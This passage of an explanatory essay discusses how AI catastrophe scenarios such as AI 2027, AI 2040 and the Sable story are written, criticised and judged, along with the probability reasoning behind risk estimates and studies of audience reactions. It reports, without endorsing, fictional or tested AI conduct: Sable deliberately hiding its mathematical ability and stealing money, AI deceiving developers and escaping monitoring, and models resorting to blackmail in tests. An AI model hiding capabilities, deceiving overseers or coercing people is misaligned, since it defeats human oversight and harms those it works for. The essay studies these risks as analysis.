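The hopeful ending was harder to write. The team tried for a while to tell a story in which people slowed down long enough to be fairly sure their AI was safe, but couldn't make the international politics believable. In the published version, the characters gain only a few months and are lucky that the new design works. MIRI's *Thoughts on AI 2027* says this ending contains "wildly optimistic miracles" and treats only the race ending as realistic. Lifland largely agrees that the hopeful ending depends on luck. The website offers the two endings as a choice, but this doesn't mean they are equally likely.

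### How the AI 2027 team worked

Lifland wrote a first draft in early 2024, more than a year before publication. Kokotajlo and colleagues report that they wrote the first period, up to mid-2025, then the next, and so on to the end. They then threw this version away and started again. They drew on about 25 tabletop exercises and on comments from over 100 people, including dozens of experts in AI governance and dozens in AI technical research. Alexander rewrote the text to make it more engaging.

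AI Futures Project's *About Us* describes the exercise, in which 8 to 14 people spend four hours playing out what happens after an American company builds an AI that is better than any human programmer and China steals it. There are always cyberattacks, sometimes an invasion of Taiwan, and in a few cases a world war. The game starts in April 2027 because the team considers that the last moment in the scenario that feels "anywhere close to a robust prediction". The leaked memo, the vote and the deaths, which are the most frightening part of the scenario, all come later, so by the team's own account they are the least certain.

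The writers sometimes had to be specific about things they didn't know. For the AI's goals, they listed several possibilities and used the one they thought most likely, which Lifland recalls giving a probability of perhaps 10% or 20%. The team made its forecasts of computing power early and used them directly in the story. The detailed forecasts of when each kind of AI would arrive came later, when moving events by a year would have required a lot of rewriting, so the team changed little. Lifland describes those forecasts as mainly an explanation of the team's reasoning. The plot was partly in place before them, though readers who see graphs beside a story may assume that the plot was based on the graphs.

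In jasmi.news' *forecasts vs. fiction (ft. daniel kokotajlo)*, Kokotajlo says that most fiction aims to entertain or to prove a point, whereas in writing scenarios he was trying to guess what would actually happen. He values the process of writing as much as the result, because going year by year raises questions that an abstract argument doesn't. While writing an earlier, unpublished scenario, for example, he realised that companies a few months behind the leader would suddenly have a reason to demand safety rules.

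His favourite discovery came from an exercise in which the players asked their advanced AI to build a lie detector that worked, something nobody on the team had thought about before. Leaders could now prove they were keeping to a treaty, which allowed treaties that nobody would have trusted otherwise. But the president also used it to test officials' loyalty, and the game ended in a coup and a counter-coup.

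Scenarios also help people disagree usefully, because two people who have each written one can find where their stories diverge and later see who was right. Kokotajlo particularly wants optimists to write scenarios that explain how developers will make AI safe and who will control it. He worries most that companies will quote *AI 2027* to investors, or use it to justify cutting corners because a rival might build superintelligence first.

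### A scenario that recommends

*AI 2027* was presented as a prediction, not a recommendation. In *Footnotes*, AI Futures Project writes that it hopes the events depicted never happen. Its next large scenario, *AI 2040*, by Kokotajlo, Larsen and colleagues (2026), came out on 9 July and instead describes what they think governments should do. In the story, superintelligence would have arrived in 2030, but the United States and China agree to delay it until 2040. Axios' *First look* (2026) lists the main measures as slowing research, making AI companies more open and spreading power among more companies and countries.

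The team had failed to write a believable long slowdown for *AI 2027*, so this time it allowed itself one large assumption. In the scenario, the American government makes only good choices, while everyone else follows their own interests and cheats when that helps them, as Alexander explains in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026). The two countries therefore need an agreement that works without trust. They control the supply of new chips, track down existing ones and move them to data centres that both sides can inspect.

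The team estimates that inspectors could find 98.5% of existing chips, and calculates that a secret project using the other 1.5% would need more than ten years to become a serious threat. The length of the story depends partly on that delay, because the two governments have to finish making AI safe before a secret project could catch up.

Writing the story also exposed a gap in the plan. AI Futures Project's *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy* describes how the writers had the two countries agree to a pause, then noticed that much of the technology for checking the agreement didn't exist yet. They went back and added a crash programme to develop it.

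A scenario can recommend a future that its writers consider unlikely. In an interview published by Rodriguez and Cox (2026), Kokotajlo and his colleagues put the chance of this plan or something like it happening at 5% to 20%. Kokotajlo adds that even then, the chance of catastrophe would be roughly 15%. Alexander sees the plan as a minimum standard and thinks anyone who proposes a different policy should be able to describe where it leads and why that is better.

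Some readers doubted the politics. A commenter under the announcement asked why a frightened government wouldn't just take over the AI companies, which many voters already dislike. Another, in a forum thread on *AI 2040*, thought much of it was too "out there" to persuade policymakers. An explainer can still use *AI 2040* when a frightened listener asks what people should do instead, but should keep it separate from the story of how the harm happens, because otherwise the listener may not know which parts the speaker expects and which are only hopes.

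### Short and long versions

*AI 2027* took five people more than half a year of full-time work. Kokotajlo estimates that a shorter scenario he published in 2021 took him about two months at half-time. At workshops, his team gives people three hours to write a scenario, then posts the results on a wall, ordered by how fast events move in them. The AI Futures Project thinks even a single page is better than nothing.

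Stories by one writer, such as Joshua Clymer's *How AI Might Take Over in 2 Years* (2025), fall between these extremes. The AI Futures Project offered $2,500 for good alternatives to its own scenario and said Clymer's would have qualified.

A full scenario gives the writer room to show how people respond. A 150-word version can include officials who notice something odd and fail to act, but a longer one can also show what they knew, what they stood to lose by delaying, and who argued for a delay. These details answer "Why didn't they just switch it off?" much better than a sentence about competition. The extra length also makes contradictions easier to find, as it did with the missing technology in *AI 2040*.

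But a long story takes time to read, contains more to dispute, and is less likely to come true in every detail. A busy official may need the main points on one page. It makes sense to start with the short chain and add detail only at the step the listener doubts.

### What critics say about the stories

Several reviewers disliked Sable as fiction. *The end is nigh* (Ball, 2025), in the Spectator, called it "third-rate sci-fi" and noted that sceptics in the book's stories tend to laugh at a wiser character shortly before dying horribly. Transformer's *Book Review*, which is sympathetic to the book's aims, complained of "fantasy-novel flourishes", unexplained technical terms and too little evidence from real AI systems.

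A story can also be bad evidence, even when it is told well. I'd Rather Be Writing's *Book review* describes imagining the end of the world as enjoyable but objects that a writer can twist a story to prove almost anything. Someone could write an equally vivid version in which Galvanic's smaller AI raises the alarm on the first night.

Yudkowsky and Soares reply that their case rests on the arguments in the first part of the book, and that the story only shows how those arguments might fit together. They invite unconvinced readers to write an equally detailed story in which things go well. In their experience, the AI in such stories is unrealistically easy to align or unrealistically powerless. The challenge is fair, since optimists should be specific too. But it can't settle the dispute, because people who disagree about how hard AI is to align will also disagree about which stories are unrealistic.

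The reply works for details that illustrate the argument, such as how Sable gets its money, but less well for anything the argument needs. Collier points out that the story relies heavily on AI going very quickly from less capable than people to far more capable, and that the book gives this idea two sentences in its introduction. Slower progress would call for different policies. Yudkowsky told Collier that his arguments don't depend on such a jump. Ball similarly complains that the book skips the route from today's AI to one that could kill everyone. If these critics are right, the story takes the place of a missing step in the argument. The video version doesn't settle this, since its sources still include one for a single run that produces huge progress.

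Critics have said similar things about *AI 2027*. Marcus, in *The “AI 2027” Scenario*, praises its aim of getting people to act but calls it "a work of fiction, not a work of science". In the story, OpenBrain builds five systems, Agent-1 to Agent-5, each far better than the last, but Marcus finds no real account of how one leads to the next. *AI 2027* names breakthroughs such as "neuralese recurrence" without showing how anyone would achieve them.

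Marcus, with help from the novelist Ewan Morrison, also describes how the storytelling hides this. When readers might expect to learn how Agent-3 works, the scene moves to the White House, where the president's advisers have already seen it and agree that human-level AI is close. Their reaction makes the system seem real. The language becomes more emotional as the story goes on.

Readers can't reasonably expect full technical detail, because anyone who could describe these breakthroughs exactly could probably build the systems. Forecasters can extend a trend without knowing what will continue it, and some of the scenario's predictions, such as the rapid rise of coding agents, have come true. But Marcus is right that a scene of people reacting to a machine is not evidence that the machine is possible. A writer who includes such a scene should give reasons to think the machine is possible or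 admit to guessing.

### Can readers keep the story and the argument apart?

*AI 2027* came with research supplements on computing power, timing, the AI's goals and other questions. In Astral Codex Ten's *My Takeaways From AI 2027*, Alexander writes that the supplements turn a "cool story" into a contribution to the debate, but that many people seemed not to know they existed. In *The AI 2027 doomsday scenario has officially been postponed*, Marcus reports that Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser, was angry when one of the scenario's authors later moved the expected date back. But Kokotajlo thinks most readers understood that the scenario was only one possibility. These are impressions and single cases, so they don't show how common the confusion is.

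The format is likely to confuse readers because a story can't easily show which parts its writers are sure of. The AI Futures Project acknowledges this problem, noting that nobody wants to read "Then, with 38% probability, the United States nationalizes AGI". It recommends using footnotes and expandable boxes for this information. It also warns that writers may become too confident in their own scenarios, since people tend to think events are more likely when they can easily imagine them.

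*Slopworld 2035*, a story about mediocre AI leading to disaster, says at the beginning that it isn't a forecast and that its events probably won't happen. The first part tells the story and the second presents the real evidence, with sources, so readers can reject the plot and still consider the evidence.

Writers can also test each detail by changing it. If Sable had earned its money instead of stealing it, the ending would have been the same, so the theft is only an illustration. If Galvanic's monitoring had caught the change in Sable's reasoning, the story would have stopped there, so the monitoring's failure is a claim that the writer needs to defend outside the story.

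### A checklist of failures

The AI Futures Project suggests that scenario writers keep asking what happens next and whether anyone could do better for themselves by acting differently. A commenter objected that governments often act out of ego or on a whim. That is true, and the project allows for people who act against their own interests if the writer gives a reason.

| Failure | How it shows | Example | Repair |
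|---|---|---|---|
| A stupid opponent | People miss obvious precautions, or a sceptic appears only to be proved wrong | The scoffing characters Ball noticed | Give people the best defence you can think of, and let some of it work |
| A convenient coincidence | Unrelated events all help the same side or support the same lesson | A contest entry in which the Pope gives a speech and the world then unites | Reverse one of the events and see whether the outcome changes |
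| An unexplained jump | The system gains an ability between scenes, or people react to it before anyone explains it | The series from Agent-1 to Agent-5 | Give the mechanism, or say openly that it is a guess |
| A single point on which all depends | Without one discovery or decision, the harm disappears | Parallel scaling in the book's version of Sable | Show another way past that point, or defend it with evidence |
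| Someone who ignores their own interests | A person or country passes up an obvious advantage for no stated reason | A treaty that nobody tries to break | Ask what each side would gain by cheating |

The contest entry comes from the interview with Kokotajlo, whose team received about 15 scenarios, most of them weak. Writers are less likely to notice a coincidence that suits their own assumptions. *SE Gyges' response to AI 2027* observes that OpenBrain's competitors fade away, that the Chinese AI is misaligned in both endings, and that only the American one might be safe. Worries about safety and about America losing the race therefore always lead to the same conclusion. Each choice may have had its own reason, but readers are entitled to ask for it.

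The 150-word story about automated industry does not explain how the unintended goal arises, and it relies on a convenient coincidence to make the copies cooperate. Its outcome also depends entirely on the failure to agree on a shutdown. A longer version should develop these three points before adding more detail about the drones.

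## Stating how likely a detailed story is

Each added detail makes a story easier to picture but less likely to come true as told. Suppose a speaker telling the 150-word story about automated industry adds that the AI earns its first money by running online shops. Listeners can now picture that step, but the AI could earn the money in many other ways, and any of them would make the new version wrong.

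The conjunction rule makes this exact. For any two events, A and B:

P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B given A)

The probability that A and B both happen is the probability of A multiplied by the probability that B happens if A does. The second number can't be more than 1, so the probability of both events can't be higher than the probability of A alone. People who judge a detailed combination of events more likely than one of the events in it commit the conjunction fallacy.

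### Why a detailed story feels likely

In July 1982 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman questioned 115 people at a forecasting congress in Istanbul, most of them professional analysts. Some estimated the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. Others estimated the probability of both a Russian invasion of Poland and such a suspension. The geometric mean of the estimates was 0.14% for a suspension and 0.47% for an invasion and a suspension together. The forecasters rated the combination more than three times as likely, although it can't happen without a suspension.

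The effect was smaller for a question about oil. The average probability estimate was 0.22% for a 30% fall in American consumption, and 0.36% for the same fall together with a dramatic rise in prices.

The invasion and the price rise each supply a cause. Someone who hears only that relations will break down has to think of a reason, and may not find a good one. An AI scenario supplies a cause at every step, which helps people understand a pathway but can also make them too confident in it. When Tversky and Kahneman published these results in 1983, they accepted that scenarios can stimulate the imagination and show that an outcome is feasible, but warned against using them as the main way to judge how likely it is.

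Hundreds of studies have since examined how people judge combinations of events, and the error appears in a wide range of populations, according to *Exploring the Overestimation of Conjunctive Probabilities*. It is also hard to notice. As *Burdensome Details* points out, each forecaster in Istanbul saw only one of the two statements, so nobody could compare them. A person who hears one scenario about AI likewise has no second version to compare it with.

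Asking people to count cases seems to help them judge how likely a detailed story is. Tversky and Kahneman asked students what percentage of men in a health survey had had a heart attack, and what percentage were over 55 and had had one. About 65% of the students gave a higher figure for the second group, which is impossible. When the question was about 100 men, only 25% made the mistake, and only 11% did if they also estimated how many of the men were over 55. A speaker can say, "Imagine 100 ways the next 30 years could go. In how many does AI take control? And in how many of those does it start with online shops?" This may work less well for imagined futures than for men in a survey, but it does make the listener notice that the second number can't be larger.

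### Listing the ways it could happen

Speakers who want to avoid relying on one story often list several, but this also affects how likely people think the same event is. *Support Theory* (1994), by Tversky and Derek Koehler, proposes that people judge descriptions of events rather than the events themselves, so spelling out the ways something could happen makes it seem more probable.

Doctors do this too, as Redelmeier, Koehler and colleagues found in *Probability Judgment in Medicine* (1995). They described a young woman with abdominal pain to 59 hospital doctors at Stanford. Half of the doctors gave probabilities for gastroenteritis, ectopic pregnancy and "none of the above", with "none of the above" averaging 50%. The others saw a list that also named appendicitis and two more conditions. On average, they gave those three conditions and "none of the above" a combined 69%, and gave gastroenteritis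 16%, compared with 31% in the first group.

In a second test, 52 experienced doctors in Tel Aviv read about a man with a heart attack. Each estimated the chance of one of four outcomes, ranging from dying in hospital to living more than ten years. Exactly one of the four had to happen, so the estimates should have added up to 100%, but the averages were 14%, 26%, 55% and 69%, which add up to 164%. When medical students in Toronto judged only whether the man would survive his hospital stay or die during it, the two averages added up to 99%. People seem to underestimate the chance of outcomes that aren't named.

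A list of dangers can therefore correct a listener's estimate by reminding them of a real possibility, as the longer list probably reminded some doctors of appendicitis. But it can also distort the estimate if the speaker describes five ways AI could kill everyone and then adds only "or it might be fine", because only the bad outcomes are spelled out. Redelmeier and colleagues advise doctors to compare possibilities at similar levels of detail. For AI, that means also describing how things could go well, for example because developers catch the problem early, governments restrict the systems, or training works better than the speaker fears.

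Adding examples to a list can also make an event seem less likely. Hadjichristidis, Sloman and Wisniewski (2001), in *Judging the Probability of Representative and Unrepresentative Unpackings*, asked 162 students questions such as how likely it was that Sarah, a happy eight-year-old who loves her stuffed animals, hated some types of pets. The average answer was about 56% when the question gave no example, nearly the same when it mentioned a typical one, such as tarantulas, and about 45% when it mentioned an untypical one, such as horses. If the same is true of AI, a speaker who starts the list with microscopic machines may make the whole danger seem less likely.

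### Ten steps and five routes

A speaker who wants to give numerical probabilities needs one calculation for the steps within a story and another for several stories that end in the same harm.

A detailed story can be unlikely even if each of its steps is likely, because the chance of the whole story is the product of the chances of its steps. For example, if a story has ten steps, and each has an 80% chance of happening once all the earlier ones have happened, the chance of the whole story is 0.8^10, or about 11%.

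When any of several routes could lead to disaster, the chance that at least one does is one minus the chance that they all fail. If there are five independent routes, each with a 10% chance of leading to disaster, the chance that all five fail is 0.9^5, or about 59%, so the chance that at least one succeeds is about 41%. But if the same unknown fact decides all five, the chance of disaster stays near 10%.

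Routes to an AI disaster are probably only partly independent, because most need a capable system with goals that conflict with ours. Suppose there is a 20% chance that such a system exists and, if it does, each of five routes has an independent 50% chance of working. Each route then has a 10% chance overall, and the chance that at least one works is 0.2 × (1 − 0.5^5), or about 19%. Adding more routes that need such a system cannot raise that chance above 20%.

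| What the speaker describes | Assumption | Chance of the harm |
|---|---|---|
| One story with 10 steps at 80% | Each figure assumes the earlier steps have happened | 11% |
| One story with 20 steps at 80% | The same | 1% |
| Five routes at 10% | Independent | 41% |
| Twenty routes at 10% | Independent | 88% |
| Five routes at 10% | All need a condition with a 20% chance | 19% |
| Five routes at 10% | Stand or fall together | About 10% |

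Dividing a step into smaller ones shouldn't change the chance of completing it. Ten steps with an 80% chance each give a total of about 11%. A sceptic can make the danger look negligible by dividing those ten steps into twenty and still giving each one 80%, which sounds generous but lowers the total to about 1%. Each half-step would need about 89% to keep the total at 11%.

Conversely, a speaker who wants to frighten people can inflate the probability of harm by listing twenty routes to it, giving each a 10% chance and treating them as independent. *Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple stage*, a forum post, warns that slightly overestimating the probability of many routes can greatly inflate the total. It adds that people rarely do this calculation openly and tend to say only that something could happen in many ways, leaving the listener to overestimate how likely it is.

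### Is it a mistake to multiply stages?

Joseph Carlsmith, then a researcher at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, made a much-discussed estimate of the danger in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022). He divided the danger into six claims about the period up to 2070, gave each a probability that assumes the earlier claims are true, and multiplied the probabilities.

| Claim | Probability | Running total |
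|---|---|---|
| People can afford to build AI that makes plans, understands power and beats the best humans at important tasks | 65% | 65% |
| They have strong incentives to build it | 80% | 52% |
| Systems that won't seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than ones that will but still look attractive to use | 40% | 21% |
| Some systems in use seek power in ways that do more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
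| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| That loss is an existential catastrophe, one that drastically reduces the value of humanity's future | 95% | 5.1% |

Small changes to these figures change the total considerably. Adding ten percentage points to each of the first five raises it to about 12%, and subtracting ten lowers it to about 2%. Carlsmith's own low and high inputs gave totals from about 1% to about 40%. He released the estimate in April 2021 and added a note a year later that his overall figure had risen above 10%.

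Yudkowsky thinks people should avoid this method altogether. Arbital's *Multiple stage fallacy* illustrates his objection with an August 2015 article by the forecaster Nate Silver. Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump would have to pass to win the Republican presidential nomination, gave him at most a 50% chance at each, and put his overall chance at about 2%. By late March 2016 Trump had passed four stages. Silver's figures implied a 25% chance of passing the last two, but prediction markets put it at 75%.

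Yudkowsky calls multiplying the probabilities of a list of stages "a doomed methodology". Arbital accepts that a low estimate of Trump's chances may have been reasonable in 2015, but says the probabilities for the later stages were too low. A candidate who has already won four stages is probably stronger than anyone thought, and people find it hard to revise their opinion that far when they only imagine the wins. Some stages may also be unnecessary, as the last one was for Trump, who won enough delegates to avoid a fight at the convention. People also tend to give middling probabilities, so anyone who lists enough stages can make almost anything look unlikely.

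Carlsmith had anticipated much of this. He lists similar biases in his report, and calls his total a lower bound because a catastrophe could happen even if some of the claims were false. He also tried a version with only three claims, at 65%, 35% and 20%, and again got about 5%, but he admits he was already used to thinking in terms of the original six.

In *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* (2021), Soares gives the same three claims 85%, 95% and 95%, for a combined probability of 77%. He also argues that shortening the list is not enough, and that people should break down survival in the same way, by listing everything that has to go right. If catastrophe needs three things that are each 50% likely, its probability is 12.5%. But if survival also needs three things that are each 50% likely, its probability is 12.5% too, and the two results can't both be right.

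Carlsmith replied that some claims do have many parts. His example is a prediction that you will win the lottery and then, on New Year's Day, be struck by lightning while a shark eats you. The skill is to divide an argument where it naturally divides. A fact that would make several stages likely, such as Trump being a very effective campaigner, should be its own stage. He also doubted that survival needs everything on such a list, because even a mediocre research community might solve an easy version of the problem.

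The same dispute came up again in reviews of Yudkowsky and Soares's book. A blogger called Bentham's Bulldog gave humanity five ways to avoid disaster:

- Nobody ever builds such systems (10%).
- Ordinary training makes them safe (70%).
- Better methods make them safe (70%).
- A near miss leads people to shut them down (60%).
- The systems can't defeat humanity (20%).

The chance that all five escapes fail is 0.9 × 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.4 × 0.8, or 2.6%. The blogger defended the method by pointing out that each figure was the chance of failure given that the earlier escapes had failed, and that people also make the opposite mistake of forgetting to multiply.

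Harms, an alignment researcher at MIRI, answered that calling a figure conditional doesn't make it conditional. The blogger had taken a general, cautious view of each step, which pulls every figure towards the middle. Harms showed that this can also exaggerate danger. Someone who gives humanity a 99% chance of surviving superintelligence in each of the next hundred years, because 99% feels reasonable for any one year, ends up with a 63% chance of extinction over the century. Harms added that the list leaves out other routes to disaster, such as people deliberately misusing an obedient AI, though the blogger had estimated that risk separately at 8%.

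The objection is strong against a small total offered as reassurance, but multiplication is still correct if every stage is necessary and every figure takes the earlier stages into account. Someone who gives only a total has made the same judgements without showing them. Listing the stages also makes it easier to see where people disagree. If Carlsmith adopted Soares's 85% for the first of the three claims, his total would rise only to about 6%, so nearly all of their disagreement is about whether safe systems are hard to build and whether people would lose control of unsafe ones.

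Even a small total probability may not be reassuring. Bentham's Bulldog considers a 2.6% chance of such a disaster outrageous and wants far more done to prevent it.

### When the story has a date

A date is the easiest detail to remember and check, and the most likely to be wrong. When *AI 2027* came out in April 2025, Scott Alexander announced it on Astral Codex Ten in a post called *Introducing AI 2027*, with the subtitle "Or maybe 2028, it's complicated". While the team was working on the scenario, Kokotajlo's median date for the rapid improvement it describes moved from 2027 to 2028. Other members had later medians. The team kept 2027 because it was still Kokotajlo's most likely single year and because changing it would have been annoying. Alexander suggested reading the scenario as an "80th percentile fast" one, meaning the team thought there was roughly a one in five chance of events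 moving at least that quickly.

The most likely year for an event can be much earlier than the median, the date by which the event is as likely as not to have happened. Suppose a forecaster gives an event a 5% chance of happening in 2026, 20% in 2027, 15% in 2028, 12% in 2029 and 48% after that or never. The most likely year is 2027, but the event has only a 25% chance of happening by the end of that year, and the median falls in 2029.

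Readers who saw only the title could not know this, so Kokotajlo and colleagues later added their notice about the date.

The team has also checked its predictions for 2025. In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) estimated in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that measurable progress was at about 65% of the predicted pace. They revised this to about 75% in July, after more data came in. The best score in mid-2025 on SWE-bench Verified, the test of fixing software, was 74.5%, below the predicted 85%. OpenAI's annual revenue was about $20 billion, slightly above the predicted $18 billion. They judged most predictions without numbers to be on pace.

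At 65% of the pace, the 33 months from publication to the end of 2027 would become about 51, and the events the story places at the end of 2027 would happen in mid-2029. At 75%, they would happen around the end of 2028. These calculations assume a constant pace, and Lifland and Kokotajlo expected some slowing from other causes. They were also grading their own work, and a different way of averaging the same predictions gave 75% in February. More importantly, the graded predictions were about the ordinary early part of the story. A nearly correct prediction of OpenAI's revenue is little evidence of whether an AI would deceive its developers or kill anyone.

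The forecasts have since moved earlier. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, April 2026) reported that Kokotajlo's median forecast for fully automated coding had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. Coding counts as fully automated here when an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. Anyone who treated the previous delay as a refutation of the scenario should, to be consistent, treat this change as support for it. Neither change is much evidence about whether the systems will be dangerous.

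### What a wrong detail refutes

Real events have now tested a mathematical detail in the story of Sable. Sable's developers ask it to work on the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers. Sable holds back the proof, and AI in Context quotes the book's explanation: "It could solve it. But that would earn Sable more attention than it wants."

Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, worked with Claude to find a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which he released on 20 November 2026. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* reports that the proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets computers check every step, and that independent mathematicians confirmed it the next day. According to IBTimes Australia's *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), Alpöge used an internal version of Claude, steered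 it towards a promising approach, and said that it often "outpaced" him.

A critic who had called Sable's mathematical ability absurd would now be wrong, but it would also be wrong to say that the story is coming true, because Sable hid what it could do, whereas Claude produced the proof openly with a person guiding the work. This is mild evidence against the idea that any system able to prove the hypothesis would hide that ability, though a system that shares a proof could still be hiding something else. A speaker who would treat either a hidden or an open proof as a sign of danger invites the complaint that nothing could disprove the theory.

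The proof may still matter for the wider argument. Yudkowsky wrote that people had named this result in advance as the "coal mine canary" for dangerously advanced AI. Understanding AI takes that possibility seriously but also suggests that the ability to solve such problems may not extend far beyond mathematics and programming. The hidden proof in the story can't settle that disagreement, and another unsolved problem could replace it without changing the plot.

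A wrong detail refutes the exact story and every other claim that depends on that detail. If five independent routes to harm each have a 10% chance, ruling one out lowers the total chance of harm from 41% to 34%. In the example where all five routes need a hostile system, ruling one out leaves the total at about 19%, but showing that no such system will exist lowers it to zero. A critic who wants to refute the general claim should therefore look for what the routes have in common.

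On the If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies website, Yudkowsky and Soares accept that even a few plausible choices make any one path very unlikely, but they argue that the result is easier to predict than the method. However, if a writer's details keep turning out wrong in the same direction, such as always being too early, people have good reason to trust that writer's other judgements less.

### Wording that keeps the claims apart

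An illustration helps people picture something, a forecast gives its likelihood or timing, and an argument gives reasons to believe it. Problems arise when a speaker switches from one to another within a sentence.

| What the speaker means | Bad version | Better version |
|---|---|---|
| Illustration | "It will start by running online shops." | "It might earn money from online shops. I chose that because it's easy to picture, and nothing depends on it." |
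| Forecast of a date | "It happens in 2029." | "2029 is my most likely single year, but I think it will probably be later." |
| Forecast of one story | "Every step is likely, so this is probably how we'll die." | "Every step seems likely to me, but there are ten of them, so I'd give this exact story about a one in ten chance." |
| Forecast from several routes | "There are twenty ways it could kill us, so one of them is bound to work." | "There are several ways, but they all need an AI with goals opposed to ours. The total can't be higher than the chance of that." |
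| Argument | "As the story shows, we couldn't stop it." | "The story isn't my evidence. My reason for worrying is that a far more capable system could find ways round our defences that we haven't thought of." |
| A sceptic's reply | "Ten things would have to go wrong, so the risk is tiny." | "I doubt that it could run factories without people, and every version of your story needs that." |

If a listener asks for a single number, the speaker should say what the number covers. Harms complains that some people give a low probability of doom because they expect humanity to stop building such systems, not because they believe the systems would be safe. A clear answer might be, "If we build superintelligence with today's methods, I'd guess there's a 10% chance that it kills everyone. I'm less sure whether we'll build it. The story I told you is just one way that could happen, and that particular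 story is much less likely than 10%."

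## What tests on audiences have found

Most advice on explaining AI risk is based on impressions, such as Critch's sense that people who saw the slow-motion film thought for longer. A few researchers have now tested audiences more carefully, but they have mostly measured whether people become more worried, which is easier to measure than whether people understand how the harm would happen.

### A book talk at Harvard

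On 11 March 2026, Nate Soares spoke at Harvard about the book he wrote with Yudkowsky. He talked for about 13 minutes, spent 35 minutes in conversation with Greg Kestin, a Harvard physics teacher who put common counterarguments to him, and then took questions. About 180 people came. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) compares the answers of the 89 people who completed an anonymous survey both before and after the event.

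For the main question, the researchers asked people how likely AI was to cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power, assuming AI companies could carry on largely unimpeded. People chose one of seven ranges, and the researchers averaged the midpoints of the chosen ranges.

| How much people already knew | People | Raised their estimate | Lowered it | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
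| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |
| Everyone, including one person who knew nothing | 89 | 33% | 7% | +6 points |

The average answer rose from 50.5% to 56.9%, and 54 of the 89 people gave the same answer both times. The median answer moved from the 40–60% range to the 60–80% range, but a median can move a whole range when only a few people near the middle change their minds.

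The share of people who felt very or completely confident in their estimate also rose, from 17% to 28%, with the largest increase among those who had known only a little. Agreement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority had little room to rise, going from 93% to 96%, but strong agreement rose from 73% to 85%.

These people had chosen to attend an evening event about the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and their median estimate before the talk was 50%, compared with the 5% that AI researchers gave to a similar question in 2023. The survey had no control group, the speaker and the moderator ran it, and people answered the second time just after hearing what the speaker hoped they would think. Newcomers may have changed their estimates most because the arguments were new to them, or because any confident speaker can easily sway them. An optimistic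 speaker might have shifted the same 15 people's estimates in the other direction. The survey also had no question that required people to explain how AI could cause the harm.

### Reading a frightening text

Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, mainly tested whether describing AI in human terms affects readers' views, for example by saying that models "think" instead of describing the mechanisms involved. They recruited Americans with no background in computer science through Prolific, a website that pays research participants, and analysed 815 responses. Most participants read seven or eight pages of neutral explanation. The human terms made little or no difference to their views, at least after one sitting.

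Another 97 people read a "Doomsday" packet, which the researchers included to check that a single reading session could change anyone's mind. It contained excerpts from a paper on catastrophic AI risks, a newspaper article about the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton leaving Google, and a report on AI models that resorted to blackmail in tests. Participants answered on five-point scales.

| Belief | Doomsday readers before | After | Change | Average change in the four other groups |
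|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI is good for society | 2.25 | 1.85 | −0.40 | +0.10 |
| Safety testing works | 2.17 | 1.85 | −0.32 | +0.19 |
| People may lose control of AI | 3.21 | 3.07 | −0.14 | −0.54 |

There is very strong evidence that the first two beliefs changed, but both changes were smaller than half a point, which the researchers treated as a small but meaningful effect. But readers of the neutral texts moved slightly the other way, so the gap between the groups was about half a point.

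In the last row, people seem slightly less worried about losing control after reading a warning about it, probably because the later statements were harder to agree with. The researchers used different statements before and after, and agreement fell in every group. It fell least among the Doomsday readers, which suggests that the packet made them more worried than they would otherwise have been, although the researchers did not test that comparison.

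Participants also took a nine-question test on what they had read, and only 3 of the 100 people who started the Doomsday packet failed it. One question asked how an AI might seek power, and the correct answer listed hacking, gaining resources, influencing politics and controlling infrastructure. Most people can evidently learn such facts from a few pages, but choosing the correct list from four options is much easier than explaining how one of those steps leads to the next.

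### Experts are harder to move, or harder to study

Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 people with experience in machine learning, most of them academics. Each rated nine statements, such as "We can always just turn off our AIs if they behave badly", before and after reading one of four texts chosen at random. The texts were an argument by Stuart Russell, who wrote a leading AI textbook; a vivid near-future scenario from Leopold Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness*; Bill Joy's essay on the dangers of several technologies; and, as a baseline, a Wired article that didn't mention extinction.

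Concern rose slightly overall, but Field found no significant difference between the texts. Field suggests that experts have settled worldviews, with some seeing AI as a controllable tool and others as an uncontrollable agent. That may be true, but only 87 people got past the reading, or about 22 per text. With groups that small, a study will usually miss any difference below about 0.6 standard deviations, which would be a large effect for a short text. About nine in ten of the people Field emailed didn't take part. So the study can't show that a scenario and an argument work equally well on experts.

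The comments are more useful to a writer than the averages. One expert complained that the text offered "no evidence, just the usual dramatic narrativization of events", and another said its author had naively extended a trend on a graph. Russell's text got the best ratings for being plausible and convincing.

Field also found that only 21% of the experts knew much about "instrumental convergence", the idea that very different goals lead to the same intermediate aims, such as staying switched on. A speaker therefore can't assume that a machine learning engineer has heard the basic argument. Of the experts who knew much about the idea, 29% thought future AI systems would be tools without goals of their own, compared with 41% of the rest. Learning about the idea may change people's minds, or people who are already worried may be more likely to read about it.

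### A story or an argument?

A search found no experiment that presented the same mechanism of AI harm to one group as a story and to another as a plain argument, which would be the most useful comparison for a writer. It also found none that compared a specific mechanism with a general warning about AI. The nearest evidence comes from other topics.

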